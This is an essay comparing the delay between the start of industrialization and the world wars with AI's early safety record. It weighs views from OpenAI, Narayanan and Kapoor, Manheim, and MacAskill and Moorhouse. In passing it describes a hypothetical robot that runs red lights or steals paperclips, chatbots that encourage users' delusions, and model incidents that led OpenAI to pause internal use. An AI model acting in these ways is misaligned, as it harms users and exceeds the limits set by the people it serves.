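# The 150-Year Delay Between Industrialization and Its Deadliest Wars, and What It Implies for Judging AI

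## The delay and why it matters for AI

The Industrial Revolution, the shift from hand work to powered machinery, began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and spread to the rest of Europe, North America and Japan in the nineteenth. Many histories of it open with the steam engine of 1769. The worst use of mechanized industry came roughly 150 years later, in the wars that began in 1914 and 1939, when states turned whole industrial economies against one another and tens of millions of people died.

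The delay poses a problem for anyone who judges a technology by its results so far. Someone assessing industry in 1850 had eighty years of results to look back on, and someone in 1900 had 130, but neither could have pointed to an industrial catastrophe on the scale of 1914–1945. The Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815, had killed millions, but their armies marched on foot and fought with muskets and horse-drawn guns. The largest war in western Europe between then and 1914 was the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, in which about 184,000 people died, according to a count by the historian Mark Mazower quoted in Whalen's *War Losses (Germany)* (2014). Mazower's figure for the First World War, 43 years later, is above 8 million. Whalen attributes the difference to the scale of the killing, since the proportion of combatants killed does not explain it.

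Many educated Europeans expected the good years to continue. *The industrialization of warfare, 1850–1914* (Chickering, Showalter and van de Ven, 2012) describes elites who thought that science, efficient government and rational debate would end poverty, disease and barbarous war. It argues that in pursuing that hope, they unintentionally built the institutions and loyalties that made the First World War possible.

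The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, complicates the story because it killed 20 to 30 million people by a common estimate. A reader raised it in the comments under Manheim's essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), and another replied that mass-produced Western weapons had helped put the rebellion down. Some Western arms did reach the fighting, but China then had no railways and almost no mechanized industry, so it is hard to attribute the deaths to industry. The American Civil War of 1861–1865, which killed roughly 700,000 soldiers, is a better candidate for an early industrial war because both sides had railways and telegraphs. An observer in 1900 could therefore have truthfully said that industrial economies had not yet been used in a war to kill tens of millions of people, which is a slightly narrower claim than "no catastrophe".

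### From Watt's patent to the atomic bomb

The year 1769 is a convenient starting date for industrialization. On 5 January, the Scottish engineer James Watt received his patent for an improved steam engine. Earlier engines, which pumped water out of mines, wasted fuel because each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it to condense the steam. Watt condensed the steam in a second vessel that stayed cold, so the cylinder could stay hot. His engines burned two-thirds less coal, as the Science Museum's *James Watt and the separate condenser* explains, and this made steam practical for factories and mills as well as mines. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers gives the same year for Richard Arkwright's spinning frame, a water-powered machine that made cotton much cheaper to manufacture.

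Railways took another two generations to arrive. *A Brief Introduction to the History of the Railway in England* (Historic England, 2025) describes the Stockton and Darlington as the first public railway to use steam locomotives. It opened in September 1825, 56 years after Watt's patent, but the company reserved its few locomotives for coal, and horses pulled the regular passenger coaches until 1833. The Liverpool and Manchester, the first inter-city line, opened in 1830. Steam was about as slow to affect the wider economy. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought its gains only after 1830, because the trades that used it early were a small part of the economy.

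Historians call this age of steam, cotton and iron the first industrial revolution. The second began in the later nineteenth century. Kishtainy identifies it with electricity. Most accounts add cheap steel, which Henry Bessemer's process made possible from 1856, and a chemical industry that made dyes, fertilizers and explosives. The internal combustion engine dates from the same decades. Anyone who says that "industry" existed for 150 years before the world wars is treating two sets of technologies as one, and the later set was only about half a century old in 1914.

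The First World War broke out in 1914, 145 years after Watt's patent, and ended in 1918. The Second began in Europe in 1939, two years after Japan's full-scale invasion of China, and ended in 1945 within weeks of the American atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The scale of production rose again from the first war to the second. *Why World War II Was History's Deadliest War* (Piesing, 2026) reports that all countries together built about 200,000 military aircraft for the first war, while the United States alone built some 300,000 for the second. World tank production rose from roughly 5,600 to at least 260,000.

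Other start and end dates would make the gap longer or shorter, but these give the familiar figure of 150 years.

### How many people died

Of the deaths in the First World War, historians know the military ones best, and even those are uncertain by several hundred thousand. The French historian Antoine Prost estimates about 10 million in *War Losses* (1914-1918-online, 2014), compared with older totals of 9.2 to 9.5 million. The total depends heavily on which deaths historians count. Prost includes soldiers who died as prisoners of war or from illness. More than 180,000 prisoners from the Russian army alone died in German camps, and disease killed about 467,000 men in the Ottoman army, more than battle did. He leaves out some 38,000 American soldiers who fell ill and died before crossing the Atlantic.

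Estimates of civilian deaths are much less reliable, because no government office registered civilian deaths as war deaths. Prost collects published estimates for France that run from 40,000 to 600,000, and says he does not much trust any of them. Part of the range arises because some estimates include victims of the 1918–19 influenza. Prost leaves them out because he thinks most civilians who died of it would have caught it in peacetime as well.

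The largest recent revision is in Cormac Ó Gráda's *The Hidden Victims* (2024), which estimates that the two world wars together killed about 100 million people, about 65 million of them civilians. One reputable older estimate put civilian deaths at 35 million. Famine caused by the wars may have killed 30 million people, which would make it the largest single cause of death.

| Estimate (millions of deaths) | First World War | Second World War | Both wars |
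|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate that Ó Gráda revises | 9 combatants, 9.7 civilians | 15 combatants, 25.5 civilians | about 59 |
| Piesing | about 20 | 60–80 | 80–100 |
| Ó Gráda | | | about 100, of whom 65 civilians |

Piesing's range and Ó Gráda's total for the Second World War both cover combat, genocide, famine and disease. Ó Gráda's famine figures also include people who starved after the fighting ended. Lane, in a review of *The Hidden Victims*, gives 20 to 21 million famine deaths for the war, with the count ending in 1947. Many of these people lived far from any front that Europeans remember. A survey on VoxEU, a site where economists publish research summaries, puts the famine deaths at about 2.1 million in Bengal, 2 million in the Chinese province of Henan, 1 million in Vietnam and between 1.3 and 2.4 million on Java.

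The World Peace Foundation's *Hidden Victims of the Extended World War 1914-1945* describes several ways industrial war led to hunger. Germany stripped occupied eastern Europe of food to feed its own population. Both sides in China burned crops and stores. In Bengal the British destroyed boats and crops to slow a Japanese advance, and then failed to provide relief. None of this needed modern machinery, and armies had starved civilians for millennia. Counting only the deaths that industry made possible would require deciding how many of these famines a pre-industrial war could also have caused, and nobody has a good way of doing that. This makes little difference to the puzzle, because even the lowest total in the table is more than 300 times the toll of 1870–71.

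### The terms of the comparison

The argument from steam to AI depends on both being what economists call general purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which set out the idea, describes these as technologies that many industries use, that have room to keep improving, and that make research in those industries more productive as they improve. Its first example is the steam engine. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general purpose technology too.

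The third mark explains why such technologies take effect slowly. A general purpose technology does little until people have invented the things that go with it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) describes this as complementarities between the core technology and innovations in the fields that apply it. A complementary technology is a further invention without which the first cannot have a given effect. Railways are the most important example here, because a locomotive could carry bread and shells to a million men at the front and a stationary engine in a cotton mill could not.

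Those inventions eventually allowed mass mobilization and total war. Mass mobilization means putting a large share of a population under arms, up to about a tenth at any one time, and keeping it supplied. France, with about 40 million people, mobilized some 8 million men during the First World War, including colonial troops, and Prost counts 1.4 million of these men dead. Total war draws on a state's whole economy and population and treats the enemy's economy and population as targets. Bombing became far deadlier for civilians within a generation. German air raids killed around 1,500 civilians in Britain in the First World War, according to Piesing, and Allied bombing may have killed as many as 600,000 people in Germany in the Second.

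### The question

The onset of a technology is the date from which we count its history. For steam this is 1769, and for AI it is usually 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers turned to deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. The delay is the number of years between onset and the worst catastrophe the technology made possible. The early record is whatever has happened, harmful or not, in the years of use so far. If the worst of industrialization came some 150 years after onset, what does a good early record in a technology's first decades tell us about the harm still to come?

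On this dating, AI's early record is fourteen years long. In 1783, fourteen years after Watt's patent, no steam locomotive had yet run on rails. People disagree about whether calendar years are a fair unit for comparing AI with industrialization, and about when to stop counting. Some would stop at the capability date, by which the means for a catastrophe exist, whether or not anyone has used them.

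The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. Years without the event are evidence about the hazard rate in those years. People who take comfort from AI's record so far are also assuming something about how the rate will change. Manheim thinks this comfort is misplaced and calls the record "very weak evidence", because industrialization also brought jobs and cheap goods first, and the serious trouble came later with its second-order effects.

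That reply uses industry as the model for AI, a choice that is open to question. Forecasters call this the choice of a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. Manheim raises this difficulty against his own argument. AI might belong with earlier technological revolutions such as agriculture and industry, or it might have more in common with the appearance of a new and smarter species. Either way, the past cases are so few and so different from one another that a forecaster's other opinions could easily outweigh them.

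Whether industrialization did more good than harm is a separate question. Kishtainy recalls the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, who worked eighteen-hour days for collapsing wages after machines took over their trade, and Manheim points to the rise in urban deaths, especially among children, in the mid-nineteenth century. But most people born since have lived longer and richer lives, which Manheim does not question. The puzzle also doesn't depend on whether the world wars killed a larger share of humanity than the wars of earlier centuries. Even someone who thinks industrialization did far more good than harm, counting both world wars, still has to say what an observer in 1850 should have concluded from eighty years of industrialization without a world war.

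## Five views of what the delay means

People who compare AI with industrialization hold at least five views on what the observer of 1850 should have concluded. Some write about the world wars directly. Others write about factories, electricity or AI itself, and their conclusions about 1850 follow from what they think about those subjects.

### Safe use as evidence of safety

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, holds that developers make AI safer by releasing it and learning from what happens. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive suddenly. In that case developers could learn little from earlier systems, so it made sense to treat those systems more cautiously than their abilities seemed to require. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it at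 first declined to release GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared malicious uses.

OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* pointed to another passage, where OpenAI says steady growth helps safety because people can get to know each improvement as it comes.

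The argument for developing AI gradually can be extended to judging its record. Each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so its faults resemble those people have already met in weaker systems, where they did less damage. Developers find those faults in use and fix them. A long run without a catastrophe is then partly the result of these fixes, which carry over to the next system.

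In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason to trust the record. They think organizations won't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last.

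They also describe a fault that testing missed in a tool the health software company Epic sold hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the test data but didn't help with patients nobody had diagnosed yet. OpenAI reported a more recent case in July 2026, when it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents, turned the failures into tests, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use.

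All of this assumes continuity, meaning that a dangerous fault will first appear in a small and survivable form. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's statement soon after it appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he accused OpenAI of rewriting its history and of favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A nineteenth-century government that applied this standard to railways or steelworks would hardly ever have found a reason to hold back, because the danger was not immediate for most of those 145 years.

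The world wars raise a different difficulty, because learning from use corrects faults, and no fault in a steam engine caused the deaths of 1914–1918. The locomotives that took armies to the front worked as designed, and decades of improvement had made them better at it. A record of safe operation is good evidence that a machine won't fail, but much weaker evidence of how people will use it.

### Benefits first, harm later

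In an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Manheim accepts the common belief that technology improves the world in the long run, even when some people lose by it. His claim is about the people who live through the change. Agriculture immediately gave people more food, but then brought around ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. The harmful phase of industrialization, with its factory deaths, pollution and disease, lasted closer to a century.

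People adopt a technology for what it does directly, such as growing grain or spinning cotton. Its larger effects come when cities, firms and governments reorganize around it, which takes much longer. Nobody can predict those effects by extending the early ones in a straight line. People would therefore see a pleasant first phase whether the later phase turned out well or badly. Manheim thinks AI is in such a phase now. It speeds up research, finds security flaws and spares drivers from dealing with parking attendants, and so far it has had little effect on overall employment.

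Manheim knows that two examples prove little, but his search for more was not very rigorous. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history, and it listed agriculture, writing, iron-working, fossil fuels, and a combined entry for electricity, computing and telecommunications. He then asked for a plausible case that each had left most of the people immediately affected worse off, and ChatGPT supplied one. He admits that this was a leading question, and that the answer to an earlier, more neutral version left out the harms.

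Manheim also lists exceptions. Vaccines, sanitation and infection control have done good from the start, and refrigerators and washing machines may belong with them. He argues that these things are good in themselves, whereas technologies that change production or coordination, or that give some groups more power, tend to help the powerful first and often hurt everyone else. This rule puts AI with agriculture and industry. But one reader replied that electricity and telecommunications had spread much more smoothly than the rule implies, and Manheim conceded that electrification was arguable. The pattern therefore has very few clear cases and at least one doubtful one. If AI has turned out at least moderately well by 2040, he puts the odds at two to one that people will widely agree there was a time when it was clearly doing more harm than good.

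The essay is mostly about health and working conditions. War is a small part of it, and a reader raised wars and genocides in the comments. Extending the argument to 1914 complicates it, because a harmful phase of about a century, counted from Watt's patent, ends around 1870. Manheim mentions the London sewers of the 1870s and the Public Health Act of 1875 as signs of improvement. Someone in 1900 could have accepted his whole account and concluded that the harmful phase was over.

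Some of industry's early effects were harmful. Kishtainy's article for the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that real wages stagnated in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose. An observer in 1850 could see plenty of harm, but low wages and polluted air would not have helped them predict trench warfare. Manheim's argument requires that a technology's early effects differ in kind from its later ones, but not that the benefits come first.

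### Slow spread as time to adapt

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the same history more hopefully. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a new AI method, the development of products that use it, the decision by a person or firm to use those products, and the gradual spread of use through society. The later stages are slow because people have to change their habits, organizations have to restructure, and legislators have to change the law. Electricity took about forty years to show up in productivity figures.

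*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and its effect on society. Individuals, companies and governments can intervene at many points along that chain, so the speed at which laboratories improve their models matters less than it seems to. Regulators did something similar after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. They added circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general aim resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, and they prefer it to trying to predict and forbid each harm in advance.

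On this view, a long delay is good news. If AI takes decades to change the economy, governments have decades to see problems and respond, as nineteenth-century Britain eventually did by building sewers and passing public health laws. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a painless transition, though. They note that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and they think AI is more likely to cause harms like these than to take over.

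But time helps only if institutions use it well. European states had several decades of steel and railways before 1914, and used part of that time to build the mass armies and loyalties that Chickering and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise a more recent example, social media. Companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm resulted. Cars are easier to regulate because everyone can see a crash, but it still took decades for people to hold manufacturers responsible for safety.

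Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also has a large gap when applied to the world wars, because they explicitly leave out military AI. They expect no international race to adopt unsafe AI, since accidents mostly hurt the careless country. They compare AI with nuclear power, which had no arms race, though they accept that nuclear weapons did. A delay that ended in a war between industrial powers is closer to the military uses they exclude than to the uses they discuss.

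Their position on deliberate attacks has since become clearer. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs and growth but thought them too relaxed about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), states that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Safety from misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what governments do to strengthen defences.

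Kapoor and Narayanan use the early internet as their example. For a short time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, until bug bounties, better browsers and faster patching improved security. They call the US government's efforts on resilience underwhelming, which they blame on decades of accumulated procedure and veto points. This is a serious concession, because the hopeful reading of the delay assumes that institutions will use it.

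### AI could shorten the delay

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, think the next great technological change will leave far less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The amount of human research grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount AI could do is growing enormously faster. Once AI contributes about as much research as all humans do, the total will grow at something like AI's rate, and new technologies will follow.

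To show what this would be like, they imagine the inventions and events of 1925–2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War, from its outbreak to the atomic bomb, lasts about seven months. Scientists discover nuclear fission and test a bomb some 200 days later. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the American side would have taken a much riskier course.

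If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people think and negotiate at about their present speed and parliaments keep their present calendars. In their second picture, technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Societies have usually learned to govern new technologies by trial and error over a lifetime or so, which would become too slow.

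Dividing Watt's 145 years by ten gives 14.5, roughly the present age of deep learning. The match is a coincidence, because the acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe starts when AI can stand in for human researchers, not in 2012. If they are right, counting calendar years is of little use in judging AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar argument. The forecasting group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present arguments about its limits no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, in building, testing and adopting things, and that a better-designed system does not remove them.

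MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is most open to challenge where it assumes that extra research will turn into working technology without long waits for factories, experiments or users. They accept part of this objection, since they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. For the comparison with 1914, it matters which of these fields weapons development resembles. The answer varies by weapon, since a fleet of warships needs a foundry and software for a cyberattack doesn't. They claim that faster progress would leave people less time to decide well, not that it would be worse overall.

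### The wars as a product of politics

Some writers doubt that the delay has anything to do with technology. In 2017 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said that a technological revolution had caused the First World War. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, rejected the idea in an interview for the Axios article *Scholar: 19th century tech boom didn't lead to WWI*. He called it *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the mistake of assuming that one thing caused another because it came first.

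Mokyr disputes several steps in the theory that new machines lead to lost jobs and flat wages, which lead to social upheaval and then war. He argues that before 1914 wages were not flat, several countries had begun to build welfare states, and Europeans who lost out could emigrate freely. He says economic change can cause a great deal of suffering, but not war. This doesn't contradict Allen's finding that wages stagnated in the first decades of industrialization, because Mokyr is speaking of the years before 1914.

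Mokyr denies that industry started the First World War but accepts that it enlarged it. He names barbed wire, engines, chemicals, steel and mass production as the advances that set the fighting of 1914 apart from that of 1871, and he thinks they made the war longer and more intense. People had not grasped how fast things were changing. The puzzle of the delay depends only on industry having enlarged the war. The war's origins could have been entirely political, and railways and shell factories could still explain why it killed millions.

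Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) questions whether industry made war more destructive at all, relative to population. He estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648, which was fought with pikes and muskets. In the worst-hit regions, both wars killed close to 40% of the population. The Second World War killed more people in total because modern farming fed a much larger population. He adds that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths, and that bullets and shells of a kind Napoleon would have recognized caused almost all the rest.

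If this is right, states could kill a similar share of the population before and after industrialization, and war came in 1914 because politics failed. The interval between Watt's patent and the war would then be no guide to AI. Landau-Taylor distrusts such lessons for another reason. He argues that since 1918 people have expected technology to end civilization through bombing, nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming, and have usually lost interest in each prophecy after twenty or thirty years. He counts fears about AI among these prophecies.

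Landau-Taylor's comparison leaves out speed. The Thirty Years' War took thirty years to kill its 7% and the Second World War took six, so on his own figures the industrial war killed about five times as fast. His claim that bullets and shells did nearly all the killing is also doubtful, because Ó Gráda estimates that famine caused tens of millions of deaths in the two world wars. The famine deaths support his argument in one way, since starving civilians is an ancient method. But factories made the bullets and shells in quantities that no seventeenth-century state could have produced or moved.

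How much the delay matters depends on how deaths are measured. The number of people killed in 1914–1945 was new, but the share of the population killed may not have been. Even Landau-Taylor ends by agreeing with the pessimists of 1918 that technology's power to destroy increases with time. He thinks this doesn't show whether a disaster is five years away or five hundred, and that people should judge each prediction by its technical details. Manheim believes something close to this, that nobody can use general history to date an industrial catastrophe.

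### Which views can be true together

Manheim agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI resembles earlier technological revolutions but disagrees with what they expect to follow from that. The two views are compatible, because AI may spread slowly and its early effects may still be of little help in predicting its later ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict from the technology alone. They point out that AI companions and the delusions that some chatbots encourage surprised most observers, while the expected wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived when they wrote in September 2025. They also mention a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, that was remarkably accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about society. If both views are correct, institutions have time to prepare but don't know what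 to prepare for. European governments in the late nineteenth century were arguably in that position.

OpenAI's confidence in learning from use fits well with slow adoption, which gives developers more rounds of correction. It fits with Manheim's view only if it is limited to faults in the systems themselves. Manheim denies that fourteen years of AI without a catastrophe is evidence against a future war or a gradual loss of political freedom.

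The views conflict most sharply over speed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that their position and that of the AI Futures Project rest on such different ideas of cause and effect that combining them may be incoherent. Still, some people combine the two speeds by expecting slow change first and fast change later. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that general purpose technologies usually change economies and armies gradually and unevenly. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most fields, he thinks the closest comparisons would be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution itself. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but denies that this settles whether AI will be the most transformative technology in history.

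Manheim's view is also compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's. That combination is the most worrying, because people would have few early years and would learn little from them. Manheim expects AI's harmful period to be much shorter than industry's, perhaps only weeks. He thinks a short period would be partly good luck, because it would leave less time for a war or an engineered plague.

Mokyr's argument conflicts with the claim that industrial disruption started the war, but it is compatible with nearly everything else here. It doesn't affect the evidence about electricity and factories, and it doesn't settle whether AI would make a future war worse. Landau-Taylor's argument is harder to combine with the others, because by his measure there may be no delay to explain.

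### The questions of fact

Much of this disagreement comes down to six questions, and evidence can at least narrow the range of answers to each.

1. **How long was the delay?** The 145 years shrink to about fifty if one counts from the steel, chemicals and engines that Mokyr mentions. A shorter delay would make AI's fourteen years look less like a beginning.
2. **What caused it?** If armies had to wait for other inventions, one can ask which inventions AI is still waiting for. If the means existed long before anyone used them, Mokyr's emphasis on politics gains support.
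3. **Could people see the danger beforehand?** Narayanan and Kapoor need institutions to notice trouble in time to act. Manheim's argument is stronger if informed people looked at the evidence and missed it.
4. **How much can a safe early record prove?** The answer depends on how the hazard rate changes, and OpenAI's case for learning from use needs it not to rise faster than developers can make repairs.
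5. **Would AI move faster than industry did?** MacAskill and Moorhouse say yes, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. They could both be partly right if weapons and cyberattacks spread faster than changes in ordinary businesses.
6. **What does AI's own record contain?** All five views treat the years so far as mostly free of catastrophe, but they differ over whether the harms that have occurred are faults that developers can correct or early signs of something larger.

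## How long the delay was

The 150-year figure depends on when the delay started and ended, and a historian could defend several dates for each. The delay could start in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine to pump water out of an English coal mine. It could also start with Watt's patent in 1769 or the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830. It could end with the outbreak of either world war, in 1914 or 1939, or with the atomic bombs of 1945.

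| Onset | Years to 1914 | Years to 1939 | Years to 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 202 | 227 | 233 |
| Watt's patent, 1769 | 145 | 170 | 176 |
| First intercity railway, 1830 | 84 | 109 | 115 |

The longest delay here is nearly three times the shortest. A delay measured to the worst catastrophe should strictly end in 1939, because the Second World War killed several times as many people as the First. The familiar figure of 150 years comes from treating the two wars as one event and counting to the start of the First.

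Newcomen's date is the weakest starting point, because for decades his engines worked mostly at mines, where coal was cheap enough to waste. Watt's date is better but still early. His first commercial engines did not start work until 1776, and a generation later coal was still a minor source of energy. In *Social Development*, the Stanford historian Ian Morris (2010) estimates that people in the most advanced Western economies each used about 38,000 kilocalories a day in 1800, counting food, fuel and materials, and that only 7,000 of those came from fossil fuels. By 1900 the total was 92,000, of which fossil fuels supplied 41,000. Counting from the railway in 1830 avoids this problem, but it leaves out the sixty years when steam could not yet carry an army, which are much of what people mean by the delay.

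AI's age also depends on the starting date. The year 2012 resembles Watt's patent because each marks an improvement that made an older technology useful for many more things. But researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s, and the field is seventy years old if counted from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name. It is four years old if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A consistent comparison would probably pair 2012 with Watt or the 1950s with Newcomen.

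### Country by country

The 145-year delay is also specific to Britain. Other countries industrialized decades later and fought in the same wars, so their delays were shorter. Two sets of estimates give a start date for each country. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economic historian W. W. Rostow dated each country's "take-off", the roughly two decades in which investment might rise from 5% of national income to 10% or more and growth becomes normal. Frederic Pryor, in *Appendices to "From Agriculture to Industry"*, used the Swiss historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing output per head to work out when each country reached England's 1778 level.

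| Country | Take-off begins (Rostow) | Reaches England's 1778 level (Pryor) | Years to First World War | Years to Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783 | 1778 | 131–136 | 156–161 |
| United States | decades before 1860 | 1825 | 92 | 116 |
| France | decades before 1860 | 1835 | 79 | 104 |
| Germany | about 1850 | 1852 | 62–64 | 87–89 |
| Russia | about 1889 | 1899 | 15–25 | 42–52 |
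| Japan | about 1875 | 1902 | minor role | 35–62 |

The last two columns count to the year each country entered the war or, for Japan, to its full-scale invasion of China in 1937. For France and the United States, they use only Pryor's date because Rostow's is too vague.

Only Britain's delay was close to 150 years. Germany's was between 60 and 90 years by either method. Japan's was about 60 years by Rostow's dating and 35 by Pryor's. Russia entered the First World War within 25 years of its take-off, and within 15 years of reaching the level England had reached in 1778.

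These start dates are approximate. Pryor assumed steady growth between the years for which Bairoch gives figures, and the rounded figures in Macmillan's *National and International Variations*, a textbook chapter, would put Russia nearer 1893 than 1899. According to the same chapter, most historians now find no sudden burst of mechanization in France, which makes a French take-off hard to date. Japan may have been developing for longer before its take-off than either method implies. In *How Did Japan Catch-up with the West?*, Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu (2025) find that Japan was over a third richer in 1874 than the older standard estimate indicated, and that its later growth built on earlier development.

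Rostow also dated what he called technological maturity, when a country has applied the technology of the day to most of its resources. An article by Rostow (1959), also called *The Stages of Economic Growth*, gives 1850 for Britain, 1900 for the United States, 1910 for Germany and France, 1940 for Japan and 1950 for Russia. Most of these dates fall about sixty years after take-off, which Rostow called an oddity and could not explain. Total war did not consistently follow soon after maturity. Germany and France were at war four years after their dates, and Japan attacked the United States one year after its own, but Britain had been mature for 64 years by 1914, and Russia fought both world wars before reaching maturity. Rostow thought that a mature economy could spend its strength on welfare, consumer goods or power abroad, and that Germany was more seriously tempted by power abroad than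 the United States was.

A more basic problem is that the six delays in the table are not separate measurements, because all six countries fought in the same two wars. A war that began for reasons in Austria-Hungary and Germany set the end date for all of them, so a country that industrialized later automatically has a shorter delay. The table therefore cannot show that late industrializers became dangerous faster.

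Late starters such as Russia and Japan, however, could copy the locomotive and the steel gun, which others had already invented. Russia had 27 kilometres of railway in 1840 and 53,234 in 1900, the most of the ten European countries in a table published by Fordham University. The Japanese government that took power in 1868 wanted an army and navy from the outset. The economic historian Carl Mosk describes its twin policies as "wealthy country/strong military".

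Russia's case also shows how little a country's own level of industry might matter. On Bairoch's scale, where Britain in 1900 is 100, Russia was at 20 in 1913. Britain had passed that level in about 1815, the year of Waterloo. Yet Russia went to war in 1914 with machine guns, modern artillery and one of the world's longest railway networks. Britain's 145 years include the time it took people to invent these things, while Russia's 15 to 25 years cover only the time it took to buy, copy and build them. Britain's figure is therefore the better guide to how long a new technology takes to become dangerous anywhere, and Russia's to how quickly the danger can spread after that.

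### Earlier wars

If an earlier war deserves the title of first industrial catastrophe, the delay shrinks for everyone. There are four main candidates.

The Napoleonic Wars began in 1803, only 34 years after Watt's patent. France could muster about 400,000 troops in 1700, according to Morris, and Napoleon took 600,000 into Russia in 1812. Most of that growth came from conscription and better organization, and very little from machines. Soldiers still used smoothbore muskets, which a trained man could fire about four times a minute. In one eighteenth-century exercise, fewer than half the men hit a target thirty metres wide from sixty metres away. Britain's new industries did help it pay for the war and subsidize its allies, but the wars are good evidence that states could raise mass armies before they had industrial economies, although they could not supply them well. Napoleon lost most of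 his army in Russia to hunger, disease and cold as well as to the enemy.

The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 is a more serious objection, because its death toll may exceed that of the First World War. Bairoch puts China's manufacturing output per head at 8 in 1750 and 4 in 1860, when Britain's was 64 and the United States' was 21. Industry played little part in the war apart from the Western guns already mentioned and the hired British steamers that carried an imperial army down the Yangtze to Shanghai in 1862. Most of the dead were civilians who starved or fell ill as armies repeatedly crossed China's richest farmland.

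One can give industry a larger share of the blame. British steamships helped defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–1842, and many historians think that the defeat and the resulting disruption of trade weakened the dynasty and unsettled the southern provinces where the rebellion began. On that account, an industrial power helped cause the rebellion 81 years after Watt's patent. But many steps separate the steamships from the rebellion, which also grew out of population growth, corruption, local feuds and the beliefs of its leader, a failed examination candidate who thought he was the brother of Jesus.

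The Taiping Rebellion is more useful as evidence that a war could kill on this scale without industry. China had hardly any factories, yet it lost at least as many people as Europe did in 1914–1918, so a large death toll doesn't by itself show that industry was responsible. The two wars differed in pace and in who died. The rebellion killed 20 to 30 million people over fourteen years, or around 1.5 to 2 million a year. The First World War killed more than 4 million a year, and about half of them were soldiers. The estimates for China are very rough because they depend on comparing poor population counts from before and after the war.

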